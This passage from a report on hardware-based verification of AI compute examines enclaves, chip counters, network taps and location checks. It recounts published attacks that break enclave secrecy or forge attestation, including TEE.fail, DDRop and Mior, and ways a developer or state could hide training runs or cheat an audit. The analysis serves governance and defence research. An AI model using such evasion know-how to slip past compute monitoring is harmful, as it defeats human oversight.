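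That assumes the chips run at full speed. At 34% of full speed, the rate Heim and colleagues use in an example of a large training run, reaching the threshold would take about 340 days. In a data centre with 100,000 GPUs running at full speed, a hidden 1% of capacity would reach it in less than 12 days. To rule out 10²⁴ hidden operations in a year, a verifier would have to account for all but about 0.3% of the smaller site's capacity and all but 0.03% of the larger one's.

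Requiring every GPU in a building to attest would help, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that a developer could report selectively unless the verifier knows which devices are in a cluster and how they connect. A developer could also split a training run among several cloud providers to keep each part below a reporting threshold.

### Evidence from outside the enclave

**Chip counters.** A counter built into the GPU could record work done by any virtual machine, declared or not. The H100's counters are a poor basis for a treaty because NVIDIA designed them for debugging and the operator can access them through the firmware. Detailed counts also threaten privacy. The CounterSEVeillance attack used a processor's counters to infer secrets from an enclave. Tamper-resistant counters would require new chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that these would take 18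 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years before enough of them were in use.

Data centres already measure their electricity use, and a large unexplained load can reveal an undeclared site. Finding a hidden workload that accounts for 1% of the load at a busy, declared site is much harder. Harack and colleagues say that even detailed power readings cannot yet reliably show what kind of job is running. Readings taken a thousand times a second can also leak data from a GPU in confidential mode, so a developer would have good reason to share only averages.

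**Network taps.** A secret training run is less useful if its results cannot leave the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that all of a data centre's outside traffic must pass through. The device hashes the contents of each message and sends the hashes to the verifier. It also replaces some of the technical fields around the message with random values and changes the timing, because an operator could hide information in either. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the operator can check that it contains only hashes.

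The taps would not stop a secret job from running, and they work only if inspectors can rule out hidden transmitters and other ways for data to leave the building. The device is still a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

**Recomputing random samples.** The verifier could choose some of the recorded hashes and ask the operator to produce the original data and repeat the computation in a secure facility. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one is

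1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 0.1% of the records were false, a verifier making 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of detecting at least one false entry, regardless of total traffic. But a job that left no record would not be in the sample. Recomputation on its own therefore tests whether the records are accurate, and it helps show whether they are complete only when something like a network tap ensures that every output is recorded. AI computations are also difficult to repeat exactly, and an operator could hide data in the last digits of a number and pass it off as a rounding difference.

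Gloria Z describes another kind of random check, in which the verifier has a GPU run a quick calculation using the declared model's weights. A GPU without those weights in its memory could not return the result in time.

The most thorough proposal is the guarantee processor, a second processor placed beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof case, to monitor all the instructions and data passing in and out. It could count operations across every virtual machine, which would solve the problem of the second virtual machine, but only on chips that had the extra processor. In principle, it could also prove that certain computations did not take place. If someone opened the case, the processor would erase its secrets and could disable the chip. The designers expect strong physical security to take several years, and the effect on speed is unknown.

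Each of these methods misses something, so Harack and colleagues recommend combining several. A cheat would then have to falsify all of them consistently. It is not yet clear how small a hidden workload the combination could detect. Gloria Z lists completeness among the problems with "no settled design".

### How ready the methods are

Samar Ansari of the University of Chester has rated many of these methods in two 2026 papers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* appeared in April, and *Beyond Training*, which rates methods that apply when a finished model is in use, appeared in September. Both use a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D and speculative. In the table, the rating for attested inference comes from the September paper and the others come from the April paper.

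| Method | Rating | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave attestation strong enough for governance | Requires R&D | Works on eight GPUs in one server, but not across a training cluster |
| Attested inference | Near-term | Some services use it, but the largest developers' standard interfaces do not offer it |
| Tamper-resistant operation counters | Requires R&D | Ordinary counters exist |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for coarse detection | Cannot identify AI training by itself |
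| Guarantee processors | Requires R&D | Still a proposal |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Labour-intensive and not continuous |

The April rating for enclaves needs revising because it is based largely on the old single-GPU limit. "Near-term" would now be a fairer rating for jobs that fit in one server, such as an audit or serving a medium-sized model. The lower rating is still appropriate for frontier training, which needs many servers, and for any use in which a hostile government has physical access to the chips.

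The rating for attested inference reflects what large companies choose to sell. In May 2026, Ansari checked the documentation for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock and found that none offered it through its API, although the underlying technology was available. Tinfoil already sells attested inference, so customers can use it now if Tinfoil's models meet their needs.

The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty methods in the September paper, agreed on five, and rated the other two slightly more cautiously. Some commercial technology already exists for fifteen of the twenty, but Ansari rated none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the AI system itself.

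## How enclaves have been broken, and what still rests on trust

Researchers have broken both enclaves' secrecy and their attestation, in some cases on fully updated machines and with less than $200 of parts. The attacks differ in the access they need, which largely determines whom they threaten.

### Attacks that need only software

Intel's SGX got its poor reputation from attacks that ran entirely in software, without special equipment. Processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. Foreshadow exploited this guessing to let other software on the same machine read an enclave's memory. Plundervolt used the processor's voltage and frequency controls to cause errors in an enclave's calculations, which leaked its keys.

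Patches followed, but Gloria Z notes that some of the exploited features make processors faster and would be hard to give up. Similar attacks keep appearing. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* reported two on AMD's SEV-SNP that anyone who controls the host's software can carry out.

Mior is the more serious of the two attacks. When an AMD server starts, a security processor sets up the table that records which virtual machine owns each part of memory. The attack diverts the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls (*Mior*, 2026). The start-up checks pass, but the memory protections are never in place. The hypervisor can then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory, or forge valid attestation reports.

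The Skyfall attack breaks only secrecy, by recovering data that a protected virtual machine leaves in the processor's cache. *SKYFALL* reports that the attack exploits gaps in AMD's patches for an earlier family of attacks.

Gu and colleagues point out that fixing flaws like these usually requires firmware or microcode updates. Attestation reports include the firmware version, so a verifier can refuse machines that lack the latest fixes. This check does not protect anyone from the time an attacker discovers a flaw until the vendor patches it.

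### Tapping the memory

An attacker with physical access can place a small device called a memory interposer between a server's processor and one of its memory modules. Earlier work put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven built one for less than 50 euros and used it in an attack named Battering RAM to extract sensitive data from protected servers. Their device worked only with DDR4 memory, which is older than the DDR5 in current servers.

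In *TEE.fail* (October 2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended interposer attacks to DDR5 memory, using second-hand equipment that cost under $1,000. Their interposer reads the traffic between processor and memory without altering it. The attack works because current server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer who has learned which ciphertext corresponds to which value can recognise that value when it appears again. By observing a single signing operation this way on a fully updated machine with Intel's "UpToDate" status, the researchers recovered a key that Intel uses to certify a machine's attestation keys.

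With that key they could sign a report containing any measurement they liked, on any computer, with no enclave present. An attacker with physical access to one server and control of its operating system can forge reports for any number of machines. The vendor could revoke the stolen key if it learned of the theft, but the forged reports would carry valid signatures until then.

NVIDIA's confidential mode failed as a result, although nobody broke the GPU or stole its keys. Attestation of the whole system depends on a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, so a forged CPU report removes the link between the GPU's report and the machine presenting it. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran two GPU applications, including a front end for a language model, without enclave protection, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation.

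AMD's newest server processors hide even the ciphertext from the hypervisor, but someone who taps the memory bus can still read it. On those machines, Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a standard cryptographic program inside a confidential virtual machine.

No update can repair the encryption on existing chips. Intel told the researchers that microcode could not change the part of the processor that encrypts memory. Older SGX chips for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel weakened the encryption so that newer chips could protect up to a terabyte, and Chuang and colleagues think protecting that much memory with the stronger encryption needs further research.

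### Making the processor read old data

Large protected memories rely on two shortcuts. Their encryption is deterministic, and they have no freshness check, so the processor cannot tell whether the data it reads back is the latest version. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues exploited the missing freshness check in *DDRop* (September 2026), using an interposer built from $159 of parts. The interposer drops selected writes to memory, so the processor keeps using the old data, which still decrypts correctly.

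The attacker must control the server's software and have physical access to the server once, for a few minutes, to install the device. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice, but DDRop runs at full speed.

On Intel TDX, dropped writes let the attacker's own virtual machine reach any address in memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues used this access in two ways:

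- They switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and restored the original settings. The victim kept running, and its attestation showed nothing wrong. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success.
- They started a virtual machine of their own and replaced its measurement with that of a trusted program. Intel's module then signed a valid report containing the false measurement.

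TDX has an optional stronger mode called cryptographic integrity, which blocks the first of these attacks but not the forged measurement. Even with this mode on, a key service would still release the decryption key for model weights to the attacker's virtual machine, and a regulator would still accept a report for a monitored program while a different program ran. Revocation is also less useful than against TEE.fail, because the attacker has not stolen a key and the signature comes from Intel's own module.

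De Meulemeester and colleagues found that DDRop can interfere with virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP, but they demonstrated forged attestation only on Intel's TDX. Mior, however, forges AMD's reports without any hardware, so AMD is not the safer choice. As with deterministic encryption, fully fixing the weakness DDRop exploits probably requires new processors, because current ones have no freshness check to turn on.

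### What outsiders can check in NVIDIA's design

The attacks on CPUs were possible partly because researchers understood those designs well, but NVIDIA's GPU design is harder to study. Gu and colleagues, at IBM and Ohio State University, traced six paths that data take between a confidential virtual machine and an H100, and looked for anything the host could read or change.

| Data path | What the host can learn or do |
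|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's controller | Read the message headers and track commands; possibly reorder, repeat or drop them |
| Memory transfers through the controller | Infer the size of larger transfers from their timing |
| Reports of memory faults | See when a new fault occurs (low risk) |
| Memory shared between CPU and GPU | Alter some command queues, though signature checks may block any harm |
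| Erasing of freed GPU memory | Read the erase commands and tamper with the signal that erasing has finished |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The first five paths leaked metadata, timing and coordination signals, not weights or prompts. Someone who controls the host might still use these leaks to infer what kind of computation was running. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the exposed metadata and hiding the timing differences. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA before publication.

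The sixth path matters most for AI governance because CUDA uses it to move model weights, users' data and programs. Gu and colleagues infer that NVIDIA encrypts all of this but could not confirm it. They also found 1,042 locations in the GPU's control registers that still return values to the host in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not published what most of its control registers do, so outsiders cannot judge whether the exposed ones are harmless.

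These tests covered a single H100 with drivers from 2024 and 2025. They are evidence that the main protections work on that configuration, but they do not cover servers with several GPUs or the later Blackwell chips.

### Connections that lead to the wrong machine

Even a sound enclave with a genuine report helps only if the customer is connected to it. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported in July that research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that attested TLS can fail to ensure this. Attested TLS is a version of the web's standard encryption protocol that includes an attestation report in the connection. An attacker can relay the report from a legitimate server while the customer encrypts data to a compromised one.

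The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the relay. The flaw affects WhatsApp's private AI service and Contrast, a product of Edgeless Systems. An auditor who connected this way could send secret test questions to the wrong machine after a successful check.

Many machines can run the same attested software, so customers also need to know which machine they are connected to. A standards group at the Internet Engineering Task Force is adding formal verification, a mathematical check of a protocol's design, to its work on attested connections. The group may produce a better protocol, but customers would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

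### Who has access to the server

After the TEE.fail research, Intel said in a security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD also said that physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's protection and that it plans no mitigations.

The vendors designed server enclaves for data centres whose operators keep intruders away from the machines. Chuang and colleagues object that many customers use enclaves because they do not want to trust the operator. The vendors' assumption also creates a problem for NVIDIA's confidential mode. Its threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, includes attackers who tap the link between CPU and GPU, but its security depends on CPUs whose makers exclude memory taps from their own threat models. Whether that exclusion matters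 in practice depends on who controls physical access to the machines.

A developer that rents servers in a large cloud company's guarded data centers mainly fears remote thieves, who cannot install an interposer. Locked cages and cameras also deter dishonest staff. For this customer the vendors' position is reasonable, and software attacks such as Mior are the more pressing danger. But De Meulemeester and colleagues list several people who could get the few minutes of access needed to install an interposer: a technician or contractor, someone who handles the memory modules during shipping, or police with a legal order. A foreign intelligence service could recruit or impersonate any of them. RAND made resistance to physical attack a condition for using enclaves to protect the most sensitive weights, and current Intel and AMD enclaves do not meet it.

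A developer that runs an outside auditor's test on its own servers has both a motive to cheat and unlimited physical access to the hardware. It could break the enclave with equipment that costs a large company almost nothing, then read the secret questions or attach a good score to the wrong model. The developer is deterred by the risk that an employee will report the fraud and by any legal penalties that follow, neither of which comes from the enclave. The simplest improvement is to hold the audit in a data centre that belongs to neither party, though both must then trust its owner.

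**A state that owns the building.** In a treaty, the government under inspection may control the servers, the guards and the staff, and can spend months on an attack in private. Gloria Z describes extracting keys from the memory traffic as "relatively low-hanging fruit" in this setting. The cost would not stop anyone either. A data centre with 10,000 GPUs in servers of eight has 1,250 servers. If one DDRop device per server were enough, the parts would cost

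1,250 × $159 ≈ $199,000

A state that stole the attestation key from one server, as in TEE.fail, could forge reports for every server. A threat model that excludes physical attacks therefore leaves out the main threat that treaty verification must address.

### Checking where a chip is

Since TEE.fail became public, several blockchain services that rely on enclaves have begun to check that their machines are in a secure cloud. Some are adopting a stricter rule that only specific processors known to be in safe places can receive secrets. Chuang and colleagues present both as practical defences while the hardware remains vulnerable. A list of approved processors could also help with diverted connections, if the check reliably identifies the machine at the other end.

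A verifier can also estimate a chip's location by timing its replies. It sends the chip a random challenge from a server at a known place, and the chip signs the challenge and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Repeating the test from several servers narrows down its location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates software versions of this method as near-term and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

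Timing a chip's replies could show that it has left the country it was sold to, but timing is much too coarse to show which room the chip is in or who can open the server. The method also works only if the signing key is still inside the chip. If an attacker has extracted the key, another machine in the permitted area can answer instead. Where a state owns the building, the inspectors already know the location, and confirming it does not protect against the owner.

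Approved lists have a similar weakness, because someone could add an interposer to an intact processor between the factory and the data centre. A list is therefore only as reliable as the record of who has handled each machine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses a registry that would track chips from manufacture to destruction. The paper describes this as more manageable for advanced chips than for most goods, since fewer than two dozen factories could make them in 2023.

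### Making tampering visible

It may be impossible to build hardware that no state could break into. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for a more modest standard, tamper evidence, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's inspectors combine material accounts, site visits and remote surveillance so that a state that diverts nuclear material is likely to be caught, even though diversion remains possible.

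This standard suits the known physical attacks, which require someone to open a server and insert a device. A seal on the case could reveal the entry, though it would do nothing against software attacks, and an inspector could look for the device. A surprise inspection might find DDRop, which has to stay in place while the attacker uses it. But an attacker using TEE.fail needs access only once and can remove the equipment after copying the key. Inspectors would therefore need to seal the servers before the first use and treat the keys in any server with a broken seal as compromised.

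Chip makers can also build in more resistance to physical tampering when they see a market for it. According to *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026), AMD is adding such protection to its Versal chips, but those are reprogrammable chips, not the server processors that run SEV-SNP. Protecting the processor's silicon would not stop an interposer anyway, because the interposer sits outside the processor. Stopping one would require memory encryption that gives a different result each time the same data is written, along with a check that the data read back is current. Customers would have to accept some loss of speed or capacity.

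### Chips that outsiders can inspect

Even with seals and stronger encryption, buyers would still have to trust that the chip was honestly made. They cannot see how a vendor designed or manufactured an enclave, and a hidden flaw could be a mistake or a deliberate back door. Gloria Z considers this lack of auditability the biggest problem with using enclaves for governance. If a vendor let an auditor inspect its factory, everyone else would still have to trust the auditor.

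Open designs offer a partial answer. OpenTitan and Caliptra are published designs for the small security component that checks a device's firmware and holds its keys, and some commercial products, including Chromebooks, already use such open designs. Rival states could each examine a design for flaws and back doors. They would still need evidence that the factory had followed the design, and Gloria Z acknowledges that manufacturing and supply chains remain opaque. Security also depends on the rest of the processor or GPU, as the attacks through caches and memory show, and no major vendor has opened all of that to inspection.

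### The vendors' root keys

Even a perfect chip with a fully public design would need someone to certify its identity. Today Intel, AMD and NVIDIA each do this for their own chips, using their own root keys. TEE.fail showed that an outsider can forge attestation reports with one stolen key that Intel had certified. A vendor could create such keys at will and sign reports for machines that do not exist, without an interposer or a flaw in the chip. So could anyone who stole the root key or forced the vendor to use it.

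All three companies are American. A rival state would have to believe that the US government would never compel them to help it, even with a treaty on advanced AI at stake. Gloria Z thinks that relying only on vendors from one country is probably unacceptable in such a treaty. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency is also among those questioning whether confidential computing can deliver digital sovereignty, SC Media reports. The US, by contrast, worries about chips in a rival's data centres, where the vendor may be trustworthy but the operator can attack the hardware.

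A treaty could make forgery harder by requiring several parties to sign each report, so that a forger would need all of their keys. This works only if each party has its own way to check the machine, because otherwise they could all sign the same false measurement. Chips could also use a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a chip's identity from tiny, uncontrollable differences in its manufacture. The vendor would then not have to generate the secret and put it on the chip, though someone would still have to record which identities belong to genuine chips. Gloria Z counts the root of trust among the problems that have no settled design.
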